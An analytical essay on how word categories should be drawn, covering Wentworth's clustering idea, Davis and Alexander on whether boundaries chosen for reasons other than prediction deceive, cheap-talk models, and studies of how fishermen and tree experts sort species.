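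John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks features should be derived from conditional independence, not listed at the start. Someone who has weighed nine robins can make a better guess about the weight of a tenth. But if they already knew the average weight of robins and how much robins vary, the nine weighings would add nothing. The average and the variation are a summary that, once known, makes the robins' weights independent of one another. Wentworth defines a cluster as a set of things for which such a summary exists.

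Wentworth would find features in the same way. A camera delivers only a grid of pixels, with no dimensions labelled "blueness" or "shape". A mind can look for summaries that make separate parts of the image independent of each other and use those summaries as its features. Then it can look for summaries that make those features independent, and so on upward. Davis asked whether it could be that simple, and Wentworth said it roughly was. He later developed the idea into his theory of natural latents. Another reader doubted that this was a complete explanation, since people are probably born with assumptions about which features to look for. That reader cited a program that can learn three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures only because its designers built in the assumption that pictures come from such scenes.

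If Wentworth is right, the world supplies some of the weights, and Watanabe's theorem is a much weaker objection to basing categories on clusters. But we would still need purposes to choose between categories. Hemlock paralyses the muscles, while cyanide stops cells from using oxygen. A doctor who knows only that a patient has swallowed poison can still learn a lot about the later symptoms from the first one, so the category "poison" does not make the symptoms independent. The category "cyanide" comes much closer to doing so. Conditional independence is therefore a reason to have a separate word for each poison, but a parent who wants to know which bottles to lock away is better off with a single word for all of them.

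### Does it have to be squared error?

Davis admits that squared error is an ad hoc choice. It is standard, and common clustering programs use it, but he has no proof that it is the right measure. He contrasts it with entropy, which is the only measure of information that meets a few reasonable requirements, apart from the choice of the logarithm's base. He wonders whether the choice of closeness measure might turn out to be as unimportant as the choice of base.

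In some cases it clearly matters. Suppose seven fish on a market stall weigh 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 11 kilograms, and the seller has only two words for their size. The seller can group the 5-kilogram fish either with the small ones or with the big one:

| Division | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 1, 1} and {5, 5, 5, 11} | 27/7 ≈ 3.86 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| {1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5} and {11} | 24/7 ≈ 3.43 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 |

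With squared error, one large mistake counts so heavily that the biggest fish gets its own word. With absolute error, where being wrong by 6 kilograms is six times as bad as being wrong by 1, the 5-kilogram fish share a word with the biggest one. A customer who loses a fixed amount for each kilogram of error should want the division based on absolute error, and one who can absorb small errors but not a large one should want the division based on squared error.

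With three words the disagreement disappears, because each weight gets its own word and the error is zero on both measures. This suggests that Davis's hope is reasonable when things form tight clusters and people have a word for each, since almost any sensible loss will then pick out the same categories. The choice of loss starts to matter when there are too few words or the clusters blur together, and people then have to justify it by saying how bad different mistakes are for them.

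### The choices that remain

Once people have fixed the loss, the distribution and the number of categories, they have little left to decide beyond which sound to attach to each group and which of any equally good divisions to use. For example, the best way to divide the numbers from 1 to 8 into three groups is to make two groups of three and one of two, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.5625. The group of two can be {1, 2}, {4, 5} or {7, 8}, and all three work equally well as long as speaker and listener agree.

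The number of categories is a separate choice. With the best divisions, a third category reduces the error from 1.25 to 0.5625, and a fourth reduces it to 0.25. Adding categories never increases the error, so the reason to stop must be the effort of learning and remembering a word for each one. If that effort counts as 0.5 units of error per word, the third category is worth adding because it reduces the error by about 0.69, but the fourth is not, because it reduces the error by only about 0.31.

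People have the most freedom in choosing the loss, and Davis says his mathematics cannot choose it for them. If a meat substitute tastes right but has an odd texture, people who care most about taste may disagree with people who care most about texture about whether to call it meat, and his mathematics cannot settle their disagreement. Davis says that how you should define a word "depends on what you want", but he does not mean that you can define it any way you want.

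A private category can be judged by one person's losses, but a public word has to serve people who lose different amounts from the same mistake. In the example of u, v and w, suppose that some speakers give the first three features a weight of 5 and the rest give them a weight of 1. If the aim is to minimise the average loss over all speakers, only the average weight matters, and it passes 7/3 when just over a third of the speakers have the higher weight. The best shared word would then group u with v, although most speakers would be better off with the other grouping. Whether to average in this way, and how to compare one person's losses with another's, are questions about fairness that can't be answered with data on animals.

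The formulation also leaves out some purposes. L(x, g) depends on what the thing is and what the listener guesses, so it can represent any purpose that a wrong guess would frustrate, but not a preference about the label itself. Davis defends this by distinguishing preferences about how well a model predicts from preferences about the model's own features, and he accepts only the first kind as a reason for drawing a boundary. But Alexander's argument for classifying people by self-identification relied on the distress that a label causes, even when everyone guesses correctly. Alexander could accept all of Davis's arithmetic and still insist that the sum should include this distress.

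## Whether a boundary drawn for reasons other than prediction deceives

A category can have benefits besides prediction, such as sparing a person distress, earning a company money or making a law easier to apply. People disagree about whether such benefits can justify a boundary that predicts less well. An imagined opponent in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* treats this as a trade. He would accept slightly awkward categories for a moral gain but refuse very awkward ones for the same gain. Davis replies that a speaker who makes this trade is usually misleading somebody, and should at least notice it.

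### The argument from a patient's welfare

Alexander wrote *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* just after admitting a transgender man to a psychiatric hospital. The patient was suicidal and was hurting himself out of distress at being biologically female. The essay argues that typical men share many traits, and that people need a tiebreaker for anyone who has only some of them. Most people assume the tiebreaker is the Y chromosome, but Alexander expects they would still class someone as a woman if she had a Y chromosome but her body didn't respond to male hormones and she looked female all her life. He describes the transgender movement as proposing self-identification as the tiebreaker instead.

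He compares this proposal to the Turkish tomb inside Syria, arguing that if people can accept an odd border to honour a dead man, they can accept an odd category boundary to save someone's life. He also supports having separate words for chromosomes, anatomy and gender, so that people can discuss each when they need to.

Some readers had told Alexander that doctors should treat a disorder and not go along with it. He answers with the story of a woman who drove home ten or twenty times a day to check that she had turned off her hair dryer. Years of treatment had failed. Then a colleague of his suggested that she take the hair dryer with her in the car, and this worked, although it scandalised about half of the hospital's psychiatrists. The story supports Alexander's view that doctors should judge a remedy by whether it helps, but nobody in it changed a category. The remedy gave the woman better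 information, because she could see the hair dryer on the seat beside her.

Davis's general reply concerns people who redefine a word to feel better. He imagines wanting to be funny and changing the definition of "funny" to include his own jokes. He wanted to be funny only because of what other people already mean by the word, so the new definition can comfort him only if he confuses it with the old one. It also makes him less likely to practise his jokes or study good comedians. Davis calls this "wireheading", or improving one's picture of the world instead of the world.

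The example of the jokes fits someone who changes a definition in private. Alexander's proposal is about how other people speak, and a patient may want the people around him to treat him in a certain way. If they do, something outside his own head has changed. So the example doesn't settle whether listeners end up worse informed, or whether anyone misleads them.

### An engineer with a stake in the supplier

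Davis asks where a preference for an odd boundary could come from. Saying that a speaker values the boundary for its own sake would explain any behaviour, so he looks instead at what the behaviour achieves in different circumstances. Suppose an AI pays a dollar to turn a switch on before midnight, as part of a gamble, and then another dollar to turn it off again. It is two dollars poorer and the switch is back where it started. The AI may be a bad gambler, or it may like switches to be off after midnight. To find out, an observer can remove the gamble and see whether the AI still turns the switch off.

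He then returns to the factory that sorts bleggs and rubes. The engineer who programs the sorting machine owns part of the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays $2 for each blegg and $1 for each rube, counting them by the machine's labels rather than by the metal it extracts. If the machine labelled everything "blegg", someone would notice and fire the engineer, but the engineer can extend the blegg boundary to include some rubes.

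Davis scores each set of labels by its expected squared error minus the supplier's revenue in cents, so a lower score is better for the engineer. He gives the scores for the compact and gerrymandered labels, and the rest of the table follows from his figures.

| Labels | Squared error | Revenue per object, in cents | Error minus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 1.38 | 144.00 | −142.62 |
| Gerrymandered | 4.12 | 155.69 | −151.57 |
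| "Blegg" for everything | 13.63 | 200.00 | −186.37 |

The gerrymandered labels score better than the compact ones, which Davis takes to explain why anyone would want them. But calling everything a blegg scores better still. The gerrymandered labels never score best, however many cents a unit of error is worth. Below about 4.6 cents, calling everything a blegg scores best, and above that the compact labels do. The gerrymandered labels make sense only for an engineer who also has to keep the factory from noticing, which strengthens Davis's case.

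The opponent can say that the engineer has goals too, and no rule of rationality forbids serving them. Davis agrees, but only in the sense that no rule of rationality forbids lying. He describes a range of scores, with accuracy alone at one end and revenue alone at the other. A speaker who cares only about revenue says "blegg" every time and reveals nothing. Davis regards that as plain deception, and everything between the two ends as partly deceptive.

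### Gold and silver on a receipt

The opponent might still say that an honest speaker can use an unusual category. Davis answers with the example of a seller of metal bars whose buyer can't examine them until later. The receipt lists 60 gold bars and 20 silver ones, but the seller delivered 40 of each.

In one version of the story, the seller lies about a silver bar in a society where lying is so common that a third of the bars described as gold are silver. In the other, the seller tells the truth but uses "gold" to mean both gold bars and silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. In both versions, the buyer reads the same receipt, has the same expectations about the metal, and is disappointed but not surprised. Davis concludes that adopting a looser category has the same effect as reserving the right to lie at a known rate.

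We can measure what the buyer loses. Suppose the buyer knows beforehand that half of the bars are gold, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each bar. An ordinary honest receipt would remove all of it. With the loose receipt, a bar labelled "silver" is certainly silver, but a bar labelled "gold" is gold only two thirds of the time, which leaves 0.918 bits. Three quarters of the bars have that label, so the average uncertainty is:

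¾ × 0.918 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 0.69 bits

The buyer therefore gets about 0.31 bits of information per bar from the receipt. As Davis says, the amount is the same whether the seller lies at a known rate or uses a category known to be loose.

A buyer who takes "gold" in its usual sense does much worse. If this buyer is 95% sure of every label, the average penalty on Davis's logarithmic score is about 1.14 bits per bar, compared with 1 bit for a buyer with no receipt. The loose receipt therefore helps only a buyer who knows how the seller uses words, and even then only a little.

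Readers had objected that a speaker who announces a boundary lets listeners draw correct inferences, and these figures support them. A stated rule can also be more useful than a known rate of lying, because the buyer can use it to tell which bars to doubt. If the receipt lists serial numbers and half of the gold bars have odd ones, a buyer who knows the rule can be certain that the 20 even-numbered "gold" bars are gold. Only the 40 odd-numbered ones remain in doubt, which lowers the average uncertainty to 0.5 bits.

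But announcing a new definition informs only the people who hear the announcement. If the buyer resells the bars with the original receipt, the next owner may read "gold" in the ordinary sense. People often pass on common words in this way, so a speaker who redefines one can rarely be sure that everyone who hears or reads it knows the new meaning.

### Fireflies that expect to be eaten

If listeners can adjust for lies, it becomes hard to say what a lie is. Davis explores this problem in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* with an invented species of firefly. A firefly approaching a new area has a 1/3 chance of finding a mate there, a 1/6 chance of finding a predator and a 1/2 chance of finding nothing. At first only mates flash the mating signal, but then some predators begin to copy it. A firefly that sees a predator's flash still takes it to mean a mate, so it lowers its estimated probability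 of a predator from 1/6 to 0, and the predator eats it.

After many generations, the prey may evolve to respond as if they knew that predators flash too. A flash then raises the chance of a mate to 2/3 and the chance of a predator to 1/3. When a predator is present, the flash has made the prey's estimate of that danger more accurate. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, whom Davis quotes, conclude that the predator's signal is no longer deceptive, although it still seems deceptive.

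Davis thinks something is still wrong with the signal, whatever we call it. He favours Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett's idea of fixing a signal's meaning by looking only at cases where sender and receiver have a common interest. A firefly seeking a mate and the one that approaches it both gain when the flash means "mate", so that is its meaning, and the predator exploits it.

One commenter gave a simpler reason to think that an expected lie can still work. Suppose a population is 49% good and 51% evil. All the good people tell the truth, and so do most of the evil ones, but evil people who lie make up 2% of the population. If you ask a stranger whether they are good and they say yes, the chance that they are good rises from 49% to 49/51, or about 96%. You knew exactly how many liars there were and reasoned correctly, but if the stranger is one of them, the lie has still misled you.

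The same is true of the metal bars. A buyer who knows how the seller labels bars is right on average but can still be misled about a particular bar. When the seller calls a silver bar "gold", the buyer's confidence that it is gold rises from 50% to 67%.

This can't be enough for deception, though, because every broad category misleads people about some of its members. Someone who learns only that a penguin is a bird becomes more confident that it flies, but nobody has tricked them, since English speakers don't call penguins birds in order to cause that mistake. The predator flashes because the flash fools its prey, and it would gain nothing if the prey could tell the difference. So a test for any odd boundary is whether the speaker would still want it if listeners drew no false conclusions from it. The engineer would not, since a factory that knew about the mislabelled rubes would stop paying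 extra for them.

### A speaker whose bias is known

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' standard model of what a speaker can convey to a wary listener. The speaker observes a number and sends a message about it to the listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker in effect divides the possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval the number is in. These intervals are categories, and the conflict of interest between speaker and listener helps to determine their boundaries.

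A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple case. A number t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener chooses a decision y and loses (y − t)², so the listener wants y to match t. The speaker loses (y − t − b)² and so wants y to exceed t by b, the speaker's bias. For example, an adviser might always want somewhat more military spending than the president does, although both want more when the danger is greater.

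Complete honesty can't last here, because if the listener believed exact reports, the speaker would report t + b instead of t. Rough reports can survive, because exaggerating then means jumping to the next category, which may overshoot what the speaker wants. At each boundary, the speaker must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so t + b must lie halfway between the listener's two responses, which are the midpoints of the intervals. Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one before it.

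Suppose the bias is 1/20, so that each interval is longer than the last by 1/5. If there are three intervals and the first has length d, then:

d + (d + 1/5) + (d + 2/5) = 1, so d = 2/15

| Message | Range of t | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Medium | 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

Four intervals would not fit, because the additions alone would come to 6/5. In general, k categories are possible only if the bias b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)). As the bias grows, the speaker can convey less, and at a bias of 1/4 or more only one category remains, which tells the listener nothing. Equilibria with fewer categories than the maximum also exist. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener learns nothing (Sobel 2007, *Cheap Talk*).

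Opposed interests make these categories less informative. The listener's expected squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 with no message and 0.009 with three equal intervals. The speaker doesn't gain from this, because the speaker's expected loss is always the listener's plus b². Both would be better off with equal intervals, but the speaker wouldn't report those truthfully. At t = 0.3, which is in the low interval, the speaker wants a decision of 0.35. That is closer to the middle of the medium interval than to the middle of the low one, so the speaker would say "medium".

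The speaker also doesn't fool the listener on average, because the listener's guesses and t both average 1/2. When a student asked whether the speaker was lying part of the time, the MIT lecturer said he wouldn't call it that, since the speaker truthfully says which side of the boundary t is on.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, deception and damage. He defines a lie as a statement with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. In his terms, a message deceives if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and it does damage if another message would have led the listener to a better decision. He shows that every equilibrium of the 1982 model can consist of true but incomplete statements, such as "t is between 2/15 and 7/15". If the speaker swapped the names "low" and "high" and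 the listener knew, false statements would carry exactly the same information.

Sobel's idea of damage does apply to the example. If t is 0.15, the speaker says "medium" and the listener guesses 0.3. If the speaker had said "low", the listener would have guessed 0.067, which is closer. The same happens just above the other boundary, and these cases make up a tenth of the total. With three equal intervals it would never happen, because each boundary would lie halfway between the guesses on either side. So the bias leaves the listener worse off in some identifiable cases, even though the listener knows about it and is right on average. In the talk *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2024) set out to identify the preferences for which a listener is harmed if and only if someone deceives them.

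Davis is right that people with conflicting interests will depart from the most informative categories, but his argument needs adjusting because, in the model, such a departure can also come from the listener's distrust and can hurt both of them. The result also depends on the listener knowing the bias. If the speaker adds 1/20 to each exact report and a trusting listener takes the reports at face value, the listener guesses too high by 1/20 almost every time, for a squared error of about 0.0025. This is systematic deception, yet the error is smaller than the one vague categories cause for the wary listener. The size of a listener's error is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has deceived them.

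In the laboratory experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), speakers conveyed less when their interests diverged further from the listener's, as the theory predicts. But they consistently revealed more than they would have in the theory's equilibrium.

### Imitations and the word "meat"

Davis uses mimicry to show how a thing can belong to a category on some features and mislead people about others. A mimic matches an original on many features but not all. Some poisonous butterflies have wing markings that warn predators away, and a harmless species can evolve the same markings so that predators avoid it too. If the poisonous species' markings changed, natural selection would push the harmless species to follow, but not the other way around, since the poisonous species gains nothing from the resemblance. The harmless species' markings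 protect it because predators mistake it for the poisonous one, so it is fair to call them deceptive, even though no butterfly intends to deceive.

Mimicry can also be innocent. In another of Davis's examples, two people are feeding ducks in a park where an inventor is testing lifelike robot ducks. One person objects to calling them all ducks, since the robots have plastic insides and only store the bread. The other replies that he just wants to watch some ducks and doesn't need to tell them apart for that. In the same way, children in a water fight can say "Don't point that gun at me" without misleading anyone. But Davis calls such mimicry fragile, because it stops being harmless as soon as someone needs one of the features that don't match. For example, a vet who came to treat a sick duck would need to know which ones were robots.

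When people disagree about which features matter, they may fight over the word. Animal-rights activists have a moral reason to want "meat" to include even poor substitutes, while farmers would gain financially from excluding even good ones. In the late nineteenth century, dairy farmers pushed for laws requiring margarine to be dyed pink so that nobody would mistake it for butter. If "burger" comes to include vegetable burgers, customers who want beef have to use more words to order it, and those too shy to complain will eat a vegetable burger if they are served one.

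Not all of this influence is deception. A menu that says "burgers are vegetarian unless marked" tells customers everything they need, and it may still change what they order, because many people accept a default. The charge of deception applies to a restaurant that relies on customers not knowing the default. Davis concedes that being generous about what counts as meat might be right if it prevented enough suffering. He compares this to telling the public that masks don't work in order to save them for medical staff. The comparison assumes that the generous definition works by misinforming people, which an openly stated default would not do.

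### Labels given out of kindness

The fireplace example from the comments raises the case closest to Alexander's. Davis accepted that a device that makes people hallucinate a fire may count as a fireplace for clients who want only the experience, but not because the company's head is a friend who would otherwise be sad. The commenter then asked what would happen if everybody knew exactly what the device did but called it a fireplace out of sympathy, and the friend was content with that. The friend would get what he wanted, and nobody would make a wrong guess.

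The commenter suggested that Davis and Alexander might really disagree about this. Transgender people might be happy for others to use their preferred words out of care, or they might want the words to carry their usual implications. The commenter said that deciding between these involved empirical questions. Another possibility was that a community uses a shared word to express its values, by signaling that its members rarely treat two groups differently. If they did treat the groups differently, the word would be deceptive about their values and not about anyone's sex.

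Davis had approached the question earlier in *Blegg Mode*, a parable about a factory where someone has altered some rubes to look like bleggs. The objects form two clusters by colour, shape and texture, but three once the workers also consider hardness, glow and metal content, and Davis thinks the workers may want a third word. A commenter who read the story as an allegory of transgender people objected that the hidden features seldom affect a decision. Chromosomes, for instance, matter to a doctor or to someone hoping to have children with a partner, but not to most people one meets. The commenter thought several conventions were defensible. People could keep two categories with blurred edges, or group the altered objects with what they now resemble or with what they were before, and make exceptions where necessary.

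A label chosen out of kindness deceives if a listener mistakenly relies on it for something it no longer implies, and the label helps only because of that mistake. It does not deceive if the listener knows how the speaker uses the word or doesn't need the missing information. How often each of these happens with "man" and "woman" depends on what listeners infer from the words in particular situations, which neither Alexander nor Davis measured. Measuring it would not settle how people ought to speak, because a person can think that some information matters and still think that kindness or privacy matters more.

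### Categories that help to make the facts

Some categories change the things they describe. One critic told Davis that money, marriages and mortgages do not exist until people create them, so a good definition of money cannot match something already there. Davis replied that a self-fulfilling prophecy is not inaccurate, but admitted he wasn't sure he understood the theory of such cases.

A banknote is worth something because people expect others to accept it. When a central bank issues a new note and calls it money, shops make that description true by accepting the note. Similarly, a couple become married when an official declares them so, and from then on tax offices and courts treat them differently. If a legislature extends marriage to more couples, the predictions people base on the word soon hold for those couples too. These declarations don't deceive people the way a forger does, whose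 notes pass only because shopkeepers mistake them for real ones, or a man who hides an existing marriage from a new bride.

Davis points out that a job title can't mislead if it is simply a feature of the job, like the blue of a blegg. But applicants also treat a title as a message about pay and authority, so a title like the one Bob gave his sorter misleads them unless the job comes with that pay and authority.

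Declaring that something belongs to a category can give it only the features that people are able to supply. New York's legislators could decide whether to tax whale oil as fish oil, but they couldn't change what the oil was made of. A law that defines "fish oil" to include whale oil for the purposes of a tax deceives nobody, however odd the definition sounds to a zoologist. The law in *Maurice v. Judd* caused trouble because it left unclear which sense of "fish oil" it used. People also use the words "man" and "woman" to infer both how others will address and treat a person and what that person's body is like. A change in usage can bring about the treatment but can't change the body.

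### Lines chosen because everyone can find them

People sometimes put a boundary in a slightly worse place because everyone can agree on it. Alexander defends the biologists' rule about descent on these grounds, calling it a Schelling point, a choice that people can converge on without discussion because it stands out. The age of adulthood is another example. People mature gradually and at different rates, so a test of maturity might predict behaviour better than a cutoff at eighteen. But anyone can check a date of birth and get the same answer.

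Such a line can even improve predictions if people would apply the alternatives inconsistently. Suppose again that a number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that people have two words for it, "low" and "high". The best boundary is at 0.5, which gives listeners' guesses an expected squared error of 0.021. If there is a landmark at 0.4 that everyone can find, using it raises the error only to 0.023. Now suppose that without a landmark, half of the speakers put the boundary at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, and listeners can't tell which speakers are which. The error rises to 0.039. So although 0.4 isn't the best boundary, listeners guess better when everyone uses it than when each speaker tries to find the best one.

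A boundary drawn at a landmark isn't deceptive, because it works without anyone being mistaken. But its position doesn't reveal why people put it there. If the landmark is at 0.4, a speaker in the 1982 model who has a bias of 1/20 and only two words would have to put the boundary in the same place. To tell whether the landmark or the conflict of interest explains the boundary, one would have to see what makes it move. A boundary based on the landmark would move if the landmark did, while the speaker's would move only if the bias changed.

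## How people with different purposes sort the same things

To test whether purposes shape categories, psychologists find groups of people who know the same plants or animals well but deal with them for different reasons, and ask each group to sort them. This comes close to changing people's purposes and seeing whether the boundaries of their categories move. If people draw categories to suit their purposes, a landscaper and a botanist should sort the same trees differently, but they should end up with much the same groups if people mostly follow the clusters they find.

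Most of these studies use the same method. A researcher writes the name of each kind of tree or fish on a card and asks someone to put together the ones that "go together by nature", in as many groups as they like. The person then merges the groups into larger ones and splits them into smaller ones until no further step makes sense to them. Two kinds count as close if they stay together in the smallest groups, and as distant if they are together only in the largest. The researcher can compare these distances with another person's, or with those in a scientific classification.

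How people sort things depends partly on how they are asked. In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues report that when they asked people to sort by similarity, everyone except students tended to reply "similar in what respects?", and the results were inconsistent. Asking what goes together "by nature" works better, but it probably steers people towards natural groups and away from useful ones. If people still sort by their purposes when asked this way, those purposes must matter to them a good deal.

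### Fish for food and fish for sport

In 1989 James Boster and Jeffrey Johnson compared how experienced fishermen and novices sorted ocean fish. The fishermen's groups matched the scientific classification less closely than the novices' did. Medin and colleagues suggest that the fishermen may have sorted partly by what they wanted from the fish. Novices have to rely mostly on appearance, and fish that look alike are often related. But the fishermen also knew far more about fish than the novices did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of purpose from the effect of knowledge.

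*Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* avoids this problem by comparing two groups of experts. Sixteen were Menominee, a Native American people of Wisconsin, and sixteen were their European-American neighbours. None had formal training in fish biology, but on average they had fished for about 40 years. Both groups go after mostly the same fish with the same kinds of bait and lures, though the Menominee care somewhat more about food and their neighbours somewhat more about sport.

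The two groups sorted 44 kinds of fish in broadly the same way. A single shared pattern accounted for 57% of the variation in their sorting, and everyone's groups fitted it to some degree. When they explained their groups, however, they gave very different reasons:

| Reason for putting fish together | European-Americans | Menominee |
|---|---|---|
| Family or appearance | 62% | 33% |
| What people want from the fish | 32% | 27% |
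| Where or how the fish live | 6% | 40% |

Purposes explain some of the differences between the groups. Twelve of the European-Americans, but only five of the Menominee, described some of the fish as undesirable or as "garbage fish". Only the European-Americans put the sucker family in this category. The Menominee also counted largemouth and smallmouth bass as food, while the European-Americans, who usually release bass, thought of them as sport fish.

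The largest difference, though, was that the Menominee often grouped fish by habitat, which had little to do with purposes. They placed trout closer to suckers, which live in the same waters, than to more desirable fish. Further experiments suggested that both groups know much the same things about fish, but that different parts of this knowledge come to mind first. Two people can therefore sort the same fish differently even when they agree on the facts and want nearly the same things.

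The percentages depend on how the researchers classified people's reasons. All but one of the European-Americans had a group called "panfish", and the researchers counted that label as a reason based on family or appearance. Panfish are shaped like a pan but also fit in one, so the label might express a purpose, as the researchers admit. Counting it that way would make the European-Americans look more practical than they do in the table.

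Both groups used the same common names for all 44 kinds of fish. A Menominee fisherman and his neighbour could discuss suckers and mean the same fish, even if only one of them thought of suckers as garbage. The groups differed in how they sorted the kinds, which the names alone would not have shown.

### Landscapers, maintenance workers and taxonomists

Tree experts differ more clearly in their purposes. In 1997 Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran published a study of how experts in the Chicago area sorted 48 kinds of tree. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes the results and a second experiment with 24 of these experts. Five were taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education. Nine were landscapers, who chose trees for particular settings, and ten were maintenance workers, who planted, pruned and removed trees for city parks.

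The distances between trees in the taxonomists' groupings correlated 0.97 with those in the scientific classification, and the taxonomists made no groups based on use. The landscapers made the most groups of that kind, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers followed botanical groupings more closely than the landscapers did, but they often put "weed trees" in a separate group. These trees tend to grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. Across all the experts, botanical groups were the most common.

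The taxonomists had a purpose too. Classifying trees scientifically is part of their work, and they may have laid out the scheme they already knew. Their result shows that a scientific purpose leads to scientific groups, but it doesn't show what the trees are like in themselves.

Medin and colleagues propose a rule that covers both the trees and the fish. As people gain experience, their categories move closer to the scientific ones if their goals fit the scientific classification, and further away if their goals cut across it. Birdwatchers, for example, want to identify species, and experts sort birds more scientifically than novices do. On this view, a practical goal does not in itself pull people away from the clusters biologists describe.

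Purposes can also change which members of a category seem to be the best examples. Psychologists had generally thought that the best example of an everyday category is the one most like the other members, as a robin is more like most birds than a penguin is. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking the 24 experts and 20 students to rate how good an example of "tree" each of the 48 kinds was. They then calculated how strongly the ratings correlated with each possible influence, holding the others constant.

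The students' ratings correlated strongly with their familiarity with each tree (0.88). The experts' ratings rose with height (0.54) and fell with weediness (−0.59), and were less strongly correlated with similarity to other trees (0.35). The white oak ranked first among the experts. The eastern cottonwood was the tallest tree on the list at 88 feet, but experts had put it among the weeds 11 times in the earlier sorting, and it ranked only 29th. Even the taxonomists gave weed trees lower ratings, although they had not made a group for weeds when they sorted.

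The experts rated the cottonwood low but still regarded it as a tree. Their dislike of weeds affected which trees they considered good ones, not how they separated trees from shrubs. Lynch and colleagues could find no goal that height served for these experts, so it may not reflect a purpose at all. They suggest that height matters because it distinguishes trees from other plants.

Atran found that students at the University of Michigan picked small perching birds as the "true" birds, which were also the ones most similar to other birds. The Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of Guatemala, chose the wild turkey for its beauty and tasty meat, although it is not much like most birds.

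### Sorting by one scheme and reasoning by another

According to Lynch and colleagues, landscapers sorted trees partly by use, but relied on scientific relationships when they had to guess which trees shared an unfamiliar property. Had they reasoned with the categories they had sorted by, they would have expected one street tree to resemble another in this way. A landscaper who speaks of street trees is therefore like Davis's speaker who says "Foo" for two clusters but remembers which is which. The maintenance workers used the same scheme for both tasks.

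Asking about diseases instead of an unspecified property gave different results. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (1996), Coley, Medin and colleagues told tree experts that one disease affects the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, and another affects the white birch and the river birch. They then asked which disease was likely to affect more of the other kinds of tree. People who reason only from similarity should choose the first disease, because a pine and a willow have less in common than two birches, and a disease that attacks both could presumably attack many other trees. The researchers used the experts' own sorting to decide which pairs were more varied.

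The taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time, the landscapers 71%, and the maintenance workers only 27%. Almost all the maintenance workers chose the disease of the birches. They often explained that birches are easily infected and that people plant them everywhere, which would give the disease more chances to spread. Neither answer is wrong. The maintenance workers relied mainly on what they knew about how tree diseases behave, rather than on how similar the two birches were.

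The researchers had seen a similar contrast in questions about mammals. Michigan students chose the more varied pair 96% of the time, and the Itza' Maya chose it 35% of the time. One Itza' woman thought a disease of rats and mice would spread further than a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She said that rats and mice are close companions, but a tapir and a squirrel would probably share a disease only if something like a bat had bitten them both. The Itza' saw the value of a varied sample in other situations. When the researchers asked them how to check several bags of corn by looking at two cobs, they preferred cobs from two different bags.

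Patrick Shafto and Coley ran an experiment in 2003 that they and their colleagues describe in *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*. They showed commercial fishermen and undergraduates pairs of sea creatures. They used the same animals throughout, but told some people that both creatures in a pair had a property called "theta" and others that both had a disease called "theta". Everyone then chose which other creatures would have it too.

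For both questions, the students extended theta to creatures similar to the first two. The fishermen did the same for the property, but for the disease they also used their knowledge of which creatures eat which. They were especially likely to extend the disease to predators of the infected creatures, and showed no such tendency for the creatures' prey. They evidently thought an animal can catch a disease by eating a sick one.

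The fishermen inferred that disease could spread from herring to the cod that eat them, but not from cod to herring. They were following causes through the food chain, which they could do without changing which animals they grouped together. The calculation of expected losses would recommend regrouping the animals to suit the question, but that can't explain the fishermen's one-way inferences. If herring and cod belonged to one category because they share diseases, a sick cod would be as good a reason to worry about herring as a sick herring is to worry about cod.

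This limits what the disease experiments can show about the dispute over whales. They establish that people who know a subject well don't rely on one set of categories for every inference, but not that those people redraw the categories whenever their purpose changes.

People may rely on categories when they have no time for anything else. In another experiment, Coley and colleagues asked musicians and people with little musical training to rate arguments about composers from 1 to 7. In one argument, the evidence that Mozart used a certain technique was that Beethoven and Bach did, while a weaker one used Bob Marley and John Lennon as the evidence. The researchers predicted which arguments would seem strong from how people had sorted 25 composers by style.

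When they had to wait 15 seconds before answering, the novices rated the strong arguments 4.45 on average and the weak ones 2.80. The musicians rated them 4.18 and 3.53, but the difference was not statistically significant. One musician said Mozart and Bon Jovi were quite similar because both use strong beats. When the researchers asked a new set of musicians to answer quickly, they rated strong arguments 4.24 and weak ones 3.02, much as the novices did. These results fit the idea that a category saves effort, and that people who know more can do without it if they have time. But they don't prove that unhurried experts ignore categories, because each version had only 11 musicians and the unhurried ones still rated strong arguments higher than weak ones.

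### Things to save from a burning house

Some categories exist only because someone has a goal. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have few features in common. The dog is much more like other mammals, but the household has no reason to save most of those. Barsalou calls such categories "ad hoc" if they cut across the clusters in the world and most people seldom think of them. Psychologists use the broader term "goal-derived" for any category that people form to achieve something, including familiar ones.

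As Barsalou expected, people treated ad hoc categories much like ordinary ones in some respects. He gave 12 students a short story about someone with a goal, followed by six items, and asked which items belonged to the category and how good an example each was. The students largely agreed on both. In a later experiment, students agreed about as much on the best examples of ad hoc categories as on the best examples of fruit, birds and furniture. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for the common ones.

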